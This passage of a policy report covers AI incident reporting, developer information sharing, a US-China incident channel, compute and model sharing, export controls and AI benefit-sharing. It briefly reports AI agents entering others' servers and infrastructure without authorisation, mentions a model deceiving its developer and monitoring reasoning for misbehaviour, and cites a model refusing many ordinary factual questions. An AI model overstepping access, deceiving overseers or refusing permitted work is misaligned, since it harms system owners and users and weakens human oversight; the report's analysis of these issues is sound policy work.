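| Limit, from when OpenAI knew | Hugging Face: report due | Medicare: report due | Notice given on 10 September |
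|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 July | 2 August to 1 September | 9 to 39 days late |
| 5 days | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September | 5 to 35 days late |
| 15 days | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September | from 25 days late to 5 days early |

This compares only dates and does not settle whether any existing law applied. A 24-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 9 to 39 days. But 44 to 74 days had already passed before OpenAI knew, and a reporting deadline that starts when the company knows could not have shortened that period. As with Ebola in 2026, much of the delay came before anyone could report. To shorten it, developers would need to monitor their agents better and keep records that let them trace an intrusion quickly.

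The delay after OpenAI knew is harder to defend. A company may need weeks to find out why an agent behaved as it did, but the owner of a website can start checking its own records as soon as it hears of the access. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity handles this by requiring organisations in important sectors to report in stages: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The early warning can be short and partly wrong. For AI, the deadlines could run from when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect its own system, which would leave time to discard obvious false alarms.

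### What a company risks by reporting

A company that admits its agent entered someone else's servers gives the owner evidence for a lawsuit. California law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but neither law shields a company from liability for an incident because it reported it. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules will also cover software and let courts order companies to disclose evidence.

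The fine for hiding an incident has to outweigh the risks of reporting it. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion expects to lose $10 million through lawsuits and lost contracts if it reports an incident, and there is a 60% chance that someone else discovers it. The maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California, so the expected fine for staying silent is up to $360 million in Europe and $600,000 in California. If the fine were the only penalty for concealment, the company would report in Europe and stay silent in California. In practice, customers would also react badly to a cover-up, which makes silence riskier in both places.

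Regulators could adopt a waiver like the FAA's and drop the fine for an inadvertent failure that a company reports within a few days. They should probably not waive victims' claims for compensation. The FAA gives up a penalty owed to the state, but waiving compensation would leave victims to bear their own losses so that others could learn from the failure.

A public count of incidents would also make careful developers look worse than careless ones, because developers that monitor their systems closely will find more failures. Regulators could remove company names, and California's office is to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. But there are so few frontier developers that even a short description may reveal which one was involved, so the summaries may have to be rather vague.

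Companies that share information must also comply with American and European competition law, which restricts agreements and exchanges between rivals that reduce competition. A warning about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards is unlikely to break these laws. It is much less certain that several developers could legally exchange release dates or agree to delay a product because of a bad test result. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks, but it might not have covered a report that a model had deceived its developer. A similar protection for AI could list the kinds of safety information it covers and exclude prices, customers and launch plans.

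Finally, a detailed report can help an attacker. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker and wait, often 90 days, before publishing it. This works if the maker can fix the flaw, but it works less well for a weakness that many AI models share, or for an open-weight model whose copies no one can recall. In those cases, the recipient of a report may have to warn other developers privately and publish only a general description of the problem.

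### What the recipient owes in return

A reporting system needs a recipient that uses the reports. The recipient should acknowledge each report, warn anyone in immediate danger and share technical details only with those who need them. It should also tell reporting companies what it learned from other cases. Each developer sees only its own failures, so this feedback gives companies a reason to report carefully.

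Existing law guarantees little of this. California's yearly summary will arrive too late to stop an attack in progress, and even its 15-day limit is too slow. In the Medicare case, the most useful rule would have required whoever heard first to tell the Australian government within a day. The developer could have this duty, and the regulator could check that the developer had made contact.

### What companies already exchange

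Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Members keep this information private, so outsiders cannot tell how much they share or how quickly.

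A closed group lets its members exchange details that would be dangerous to publish, and it gives developers a reason to join, since only members receive those details. Excluding outsiders, including Chinese developers, makes less sense when a weakness also affects their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than expected with simulated requests for misuse, while o3, a model trained to reason at length, did better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more errors.

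This gave each company an outside check by people with the skill and equipment to do it well, and gave readers test results that didn't come from a model's own developer. But the companies tested models that were already on sale, so any serious finding came after release. The exchange was also voluntary, so a developer that feared a bad result could have declined.

Access to a rival's model can also be fragile. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access for allegedly breaking its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with the joint tests. A standing testing agreement should still separate access for safety research from commercial access, so that a dispute over one doesn't end the other.

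### What government institutes and scientific panels add

Government institutes can test models before release if the developer agrees. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published reports on both. In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had an immediate reason to share access, because it received free expert help with its own product.

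In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission's AI Office began to build a wider network. China is not a member. Much of what members share is about testing methods, such as how to run the same test in different languages and get comparable results. In one joint exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Later they compared ways of testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

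Common testing methods help governments interpret results. If two institutes test the same model with different methods and disagree, a government can't tell whether the model or the test is at fault. Common methods also make it easier for a small country to use another institute's results, but they don't give that country access to unreleased models, which each institute still arranges with each developer.

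Countries without an institute can use two scientific assessments. The first is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts published the first full report in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. It reviews existing research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The second assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly summary for a dialogue among governments.

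Both give governments a shared set of evidence, including those that could not assess the research alone. Neither can make a company hand over test results. They also work far too slowly to handle incidents. Unless the timing was very lucky, an annual report would have reached Australia no sooner than OpenAI did.

### The channel between the United States and China

The institutes' network leaves out China, which makes the separate US-China channel more important. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly afterwards, at their summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed, in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety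 talks*, which quotes the ministry, says the next exchange was to take place in November.

The two sides set that exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, also described it as due that month. Whether officials met remains unconfirmed.

Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against its safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details or dates, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

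US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an understanding that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the governments left this understanding out of their written statements after the talks. Without an agreed text, the two sides can later disagree about what counts as a major action or as human involvement.

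The plans for the channel are only slightly more specific. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described technical-level conversations with China but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

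The definition of an incident is also undecided. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments quoted by The Straits Times whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash. A long list would require governments to reveal weaknesses they would rather hide. The most useful type of incident to start with is probably an AI agent entering the other country's important systems without orders from its own government.

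Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, describes a case like this. If American AI agents entered Chinese infrastructure, or Chinese agents entered American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. A call would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would also claim it was an accident. The caller would be more convincing if it could stop the agents at once and provide records that the other government could compare with its own. Both would require technical staff at the call centre.

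The government must also know what happened. Suppose a developer takes nine days from the start of an attack to trace it to its AI agents, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, and then uses the full 15 days that California allows for reporting. The state would learn of the attack on day 24, and it may pass the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. Governments can therefore inform each other promptly only if incidents are reported promptly within each country. The victim will usually notice an attack first, so the channel between governments should also let it ask the other government for an explanation before anyone knows who was responsible.

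The governments might not keep the line open when they most needed it. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Officials have also tied the AI dialogue to the trade talks, so a dispute over chips could disrupt it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A permanent office with regular test calls would be more likely to keep the channel open than contacts that depend on the next summit.

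### Which safety research rivals can share

Much safety research already crosses borders without any formal exchange, because researchers often publish openly. For example, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. It argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Each company gains if its rivals adopt such a precaution, because a serious accident at one company could harm them all.

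Other findings are harder to share because they also make models more capable or more profitable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method became a basis for commercial chatbots. A company that had shared this safety technique early with a competitor would have given up a valuable advantage.

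*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this problem for states such as the United States and China. It considers whether cooperation on each kind of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by slipping a hidden flaw into shared software. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

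Verification means checking a claim about AI, such as that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size, ideally without seeing the model or its data. Joint work on verification makes particular sense because each side must trust the tool that checks the other. US and Soviet scientists worked together in a similar way in 1988, when they measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each other's test site and used the results to develop checks for a treaty limiting such tests. An AI verification tool still needs careful inspection, since a device that reads what a rival's chips are doing could also be used for spying.

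Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps for testing a model or reporting an incident. Sharing them exposes little, because two developers can use the same procedure without revealing their training methods. It also gives each a better idea of what the other means when it calls a model safe. But agreeing on a procedure does not show that anyone follows it, which is one reason to develop verification at the same time.

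The three tests are less conclusive for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A general method for measuring how well a model finds software flaws may be safe to share. But the questions, successful answers and details of the model's failures could help someone misuse it or help a rival improve its own model. A developer that trained on the questions would also make the test worthless. Rivals could instead exchange the test's design and a broad result, such as whether a model passed a threshold, and keep their questions secret. They would then have to trust each other's results, unless a third party they both accepted could run the test.

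Joint work on making models follow instructions would be harder still, as training from human feedback shows. A reliable way to control an agent prevents accidents but also makes the agent more useful to an army or a company. Sharing such a method may still be worth the advantage it gives away if the main danger is that a rival loses control of its system. If the rival already controls its system and intends to use it for an attack, sharing the method makes matters worse. Governments and companies will often have to decide without knowing which situation they face, so it makes sense to start with verification tools and procedures, perhaps on older chips and models that neither side minds revealing.

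## Choosing how to share AI models and computing power

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their governments have more to gain from using AI in hospitals, schools and companies than from exchanging safety research. A developer or a richer government could supply them with chips, pay for computing time on remote computers, let people use a finished model over the internet, or publish the model's weights. These options differ in cost, in what the recipient must already have, and in whether the supplier can take back what it gave.

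### Why the aim matters

GovAI's report identifies three aims behind calls to share AI. Some supporters want economic growth in poorer countries, including help for workers whose jobs AI may replace. Others want technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs without undue outside control. Governments with frontier developers may also have geopolitical aims, such as winning allies and customers or getting other states to adopt safety rules. GovAI describes three things a donor can share: resources for development (including skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or part of the income. Which option suits a donor depends largely on the aim.

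Suppose a donor has $4 million for AI in a country where nurses treat many patients who speak no English. If it wants better care soon, it should probably pay for the nurses to use an existing model and for someone to test that model in the local languages. If it wants self-determination, it would do better to train engineers and give them enough compute to adapt an open-weight model, even though patients would wait longer for the result. A government that wants influence would prefer a service run by its own companies, which it could expand for a friendly country and restrict for an unfriendly one. (Cash would leave the choice to the recipient.)

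This kind of influence works against self-determination. GovAI warns that a country that has planned around a promised benefit may end up more vulnerable if the supplier withdraws it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect that sharing, if it continues as it is now, will further strengthen the United States and China. They suggest that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, could demand better terms, including the means to develop frontier systems locally.

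### Chips, rented hours or a shared centre

A country can install its own chips, rent time on machines elsewhere, or share a computing centre with other countries. GovAI compares the shared centre to CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where many states pool their money for particle physics.

A university that wants 64 advanced chips for three years could buy or rent them. The prices below are assumptions, roughly in line with what buyers of Nvidia's H100 chip paid in 2025. Chip prices change quickly, so the comparison between owning and renting is more useful than the total cost.

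| Cost of owning 64 chips for three years | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, with eight chips each | 8 × $300,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Network, storage and installation | lump sum | $400,000 |
| Electricity, including cooling | 112 kW × 26,280 hours × $0.15 | $440,000 |
| Engineers | 4 × $40,000 × 3 years | $480,000 |
| Room, backup power and repairs | lump sum | $500,000 |
| Total | | $4,220,000 |

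The chips could provide about 1.68 million chip-hours in that time. If they never stood idle, each chip-hour would cost $2.51, less than an assumed rental price of $3. But most of the cost is the same whether or not anyone uses the chips.

| Share of the time in use | Cost per hour used, if owned | Total cost of owning | Cost of renting the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.55 | $4.2 million | $1.0 million |
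| 40% | $6.27 | $4.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 80% | $3.14 | $4.2 million | $4.0 million |
| 100% | $2.51 | $4.2 million | $5.0 million |

Owning the chips is cheaper than renting only if they are busy at least 84% of the time, and few universities could keep them that busy alone. Four universities that each needed them 20% of the time could share the centre for $1,055,000 each, against $1,009,000 each for rented hours. For only $46,000 more each, they would have machines that no foreign company could switch off, but they would have to agree on who uses them when.

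The centre would be useful for adapting models but much too small to build a frontier one. GovAI cites an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $78 million, more than 18 times the centre's $4.2 million budget. A donor interested mainly in growth might well prefer to spend that budget on $20-a-month chatbot subscriptions, which would cover about 5,900 people for three years.

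Each option also requires something from the recipient. A recipient that owns chips needs steady power, cooling and engineers who can repair them. If it rents them, the provider handles the power and repairs, but the recipient still needs a reliable internet connection and people who know how to use the machines. Some providers rent out only the hardware, which suits experienced engineers, while others add ready-made tools for people who only want to build an application.

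Skilled staff may be the hardest part to secure. GovAI reports that in 2022 only about one-fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If a donor gives chips but no money for salaries, the people it was relying on may move abroad.

### What export controls allow

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, including chips made abroad with American technology. Chinese companies could not freely buy these chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres outside China, including some in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

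According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" equals the full power of about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share their workloads count as one.

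The universities' 64 chips are far below the threshold, whoever uses them. A regional centre with 2,000 chips might exceed it if it rented out spare capacity to Chinese companies to cover its costs. The embargoed group also includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan, and their companies count towards the same limit. Those companies are unlikely to need 750 chips themselves, but a centre that serves them and Chinese customers would have to count the combined use of both.

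The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts to provide restricted access, it needs US authorisation even if it bought the chips lawfully, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS expects exporters to keep records of the centre's checks on who owns its customers. Centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A centre run by four universities may not have the lawyers that a large cloud company has for this work.

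Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a broader requirement because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter must report the purchase. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved organisations. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Indonesia more easily than an Indonesian company can. This may reduce diversion, but it also pushes these countries towards renting computing power from American companies when they might prefer to own the machines.

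The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export control on model weights. The US government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. But the government can still restrict a particular model, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

### Hosted, restricted and open models

A developer can keep a model on its own machines and give access to any customer (hosted access) or only to users whom it or a government has vetted (restricted access). It can instead publish the weights.

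| | Hosted | Restricted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the recipient | a subscription or a fee for each use | usually a fee, plus the cost of meeting security requirements | nothing for the model, but machines and staff to run it |
| Local adaptation | instructions, and extra training if the developer offers it | as for hosted access | the recipient can retrain or alter the model freely |
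| Can the supplier take it back? | yes, at once | yes, at once | no, though it can stop publishing new versions |
| Risk of misuse | the developer can block abuse but knows little about most users | lower, because users are few and known, but a thief could steal a login | users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor them |

Hosted access is the easiest option to start with. But a $20 monthly fee costs $240 a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of countries. Developers could charge less there, as streaming and software companies already do. GovAI points out that users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price, and that some AI companies were reportedly already operating at a loss.

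Open weights are better for local adaptation. Most leading models work best in English, but a hospital could train an open model further on Swahili transcripts without sending patients' records abroad. India's government has made open models central to its plan for home-grown applications, according to GovAI.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right, most recipients give up very little by choosing an open model, which nobody can withdraw, because tasks such as translating a health leaflet do not need the latest model. A gap that short also limits what a supplier can gain by threatening to cut off a hosted model, since the customer could switch to an open one that is only a few months behind. Cybersecurity is different because a four-month lag may decide whether defenders find a software flaw before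 attackers do.

### Who gained access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly American, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. The vulnerabilities the model found included 271 in the Firefox browser and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI*.

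On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026).

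Anthropic did not publish the list. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It also named some of the organisations, including Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. India's government and technology companies had been in talks with US officials about testing the model. Bloomberg reported that Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and the national computer emergency team would get access, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*.

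India is the only one of the 14 that isn't a high-income country. Its inclusion is consistent with Wiaterek and Snoeij's view that a large market brings bargaining power, but India's software companies also maintain systems for clients worldwide, which would be reason enough to include them.

Countries outside the programme still gain from it. When Firefox's developers repair a flaw, everyone who updates the browser is safer, in Malawi as much as in Germany. But nobody in the programme has a particular reason to check the software that Malawi's tax office wrote for itself. An organisation with access could check it on the tax office's behalf, which would spread the benefit without creating another login that could be stolen. The tax office would have to show its code to outsiders, though, and might reasonably refuse.

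Access then became less certain. Around 12 June, about ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of national security risks. On 26 June it let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026) reports that officials were worried about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

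By 30 November, verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Foreign organisations depend on both Anthropic and the US government for access to such models, and in June the government restored access for American organisations first.

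In June 2026, Anthropic expected that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Restricted access therefore gives the defenders who have it a head start on repairs, while countries without access have less time to fix their software before attackers can examine it with similar tools.

### Programmes with and without money

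The United States has the largest new programme, but it is mainly a sales effort. In November 2026 the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies in its American SI Exports Program ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's term for AI). Each group offers a full package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that US commercial diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers. The chosen packages also get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

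The groups receive government support but no export contracts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A referral does not guarantee a loan either. GovAI found that the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI technology, which is less than the cost of two 64-chip centres.

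The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a much larger deal, in which the department agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, or about one for every ten residents. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers. It permits Qatar to buy the chips but does not fund the purchase, so a poor country would gain little from similar terms.

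China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. Its stated aims include international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which mentions no budget. Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to the news site Arab48.

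The next day President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about 37. That would be a useful start for a small country if the courses last long enough to teach trainees to run a model and the trainees have computers to use when they get home.

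Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese organisation in July and now face the American licence requirement for chips. BIS cites diversion, and there is no evidence that membership influenced the decision. Still, a government might reasonably wonder whether accepting help from one side will make the other less willing to supply it.

The plans with the widest membership have the least funding. The February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi produced a declaration and a charter on spreading access to AI, both voluntary. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That would be two-thirds of what the ozone regime's Multilateral Fund has paid out since 1991. Governments had already made smaller pledges. GovAI lists $100 million from the United States in 2024 and £80 million for AI projects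 in Africa from Britain, Canada and others in 2023.

### Would the market do it anyway?

GovAI takes seriously the objection that AI may spread on its own, in which case a sharing programme would spend money on something already happening. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling. Companies also have reasons to find users in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees (under $5) a month, and that November it offered new subscribers there a free year.

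Adoption figures support only part of the objection. In January 2026 Microsoft published estimates of the share of working-age people who used generative AI in each half of 2025.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Poorer countries | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 |

AI use grew by about 8% over six months in both richer and poorer countries, so poorer countries gained users but did not catch up. That is a short period, and Microsoft bases its estimates largely on the use of its own products. The figures also don't distinguish between light use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, and heavy use, such as a company reorganizing its accounts department around AI.

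A country can have many AI users without having its own frontier developer. About 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States. But people need internet access to use these tools, so cheaper subscriptions don't help those who are offline. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to GovAI, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study of the region found that 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas.

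In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity to do so. They would therefore not regard an open market as enough. They recall the London family of surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for over a century, while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free. AI companies have spread their products much faster than that family did, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for meeting anyone's basic rights. Their argument is therefore strongest for specific uses, such as forecasting floods where no other warning exists.

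The objection is more persuasive against programmes for buyers who can already pay. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US government should use its programme as economic statecraft, not just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Qatar would presumably have bought chips without a diplomat offering them, so it needed only the licence from the government. Public money is more likely to make a difference when it funds things that companies see little profit in, such as rural connections, training data in languages with few speakers, and salaries for engineers who would otherwise leave.

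### Idle chips, lock-in and sudden withdrawal

Idle hardware is the easiest failure to detect, because a data centre can record how much of the time its chips are working. In the example above, chips that run 20% of the time cost more than four times the rental price for each hour of use. Even a country with plenty of engineers and electricity can misjudge demand. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused. A donor could start by renting hours and pay for chips only after local users had kept a rented cluster busy for a year.

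Lock-in is harder to see because it causes no trouble until the customer wants to leave. Suppose a ministry pays $1 million a year for a complete AI package and a rival offers the same service for $700,000. If moving its data and retraining its staff would cost $900,000, the ministry would need three years of savings to recover the expense, which gives its current supplier room to raise the price. GovAI warns in particular about agreements that require a recipient to use only the provider's cloud or forbid it to develop competing models. Full packages like those the United States is promoting may add to the problem, but since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal that includes only the parts a buyer wants.

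A contract can require a supplier to give months of notice before ending a service, but it cannot bind the supplier's government. India, for example, stopped exports of vaccines that the Serum Institute had promised to COVAX. A hospital that relies on a hosted model can limit the harm from losing access by keeping an open-weight model ready, with enough rented or shared compute to run it. The replacement might be a few months behind the hosted model. The hospital would need to test it on real work beforehand, because instructions and safety checks written for one model often fail on another.

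## Sharing the income from AI

Cheap subscriptions and shared chips spread the use of AI but leave the profits with the companies that sell it. Several proposals would pass part of that income to others, including people who never use the technology. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives as one reason that generative AI gets much of its value from training data that people produced over centuries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend the point to everyone whose work supports the schools, power grids and trade that developers rely on. Nobody could calculate each person's contribution, so they conclude that the best practical course is to spread the benefits to all. They accept that inventors may earn more than others and leave open how to collect and divide the money.

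### A promise to give away a windfall

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous. OpenAI helped fund the work. The promise would be a binding contract with whoever is to distribute the money, and the share would rise in steps, like the brackets of an income tax. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, which gives these amounts:

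| Part of a company's yearly profit | In dollars today | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | the first $120 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | the next $1.08 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | the next $10.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | the rest | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would pay 1% of $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the top $800 billion, or $160 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, about 8.5% of its profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would pay only $800 million. The 1% bracket is mainly meant to get a company used to paying while the sums are small, and to give a court evidence that the company meant its promise.

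When the report appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple made a pre-tax profit of about $133 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it would now owe about $130 million. The schedule applies to all of a company's profit, including profit from phones, so nobody has to work out how much came from AI.

The schedule's weakness is that it depends on profit, which O'Keefe and colleagues define as income before income tax. A company with $500 billion in revenue that spent $500 billion on computing, research and salaries would owe nothing, even if it were one of the most powerful companies in the world. A company with $40 billion in revenue could not reach the first threshold even if it had no costs.

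### Other ways to collect

| Design | Who collects | On what base | Who receives | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | a distributor named in the contract | profit above 0.1% of world output | whoever the distributor chooses | keep profits low, or sell the technology early |
| Levy on revenue | a government | sales of AI services | that government, unless it agrees to share | bundle AI with other products, or book sales elsewhere |
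| Public or foundation-held shares | the shareholder | dividends and the value of the shares | citizens or the foundation's causes | pay no dividends, or issue new shares to others |
| Tax shared between states | national tax offices | profit above an agreed margin | countries where the customers are | report a lower margin |
| Global fund | the fund's secretariat | contributions from states or companies | projects or people worldwide | refuse to pay, if payment is voluntary |

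Companies would owe a levy on revenue even if they made no profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a rate of perhaps 3% in an interview with Axios in May 2025. At that rate, an unprofitable company with $500 billion in revenue would pay $15 billion, which it would have to get from its customers or investors. The levy might put a small competitor with thin margins out of business. Governments that tax foreign technology companies also risk retaliation. Canada dropped a 3% tax on digital services in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

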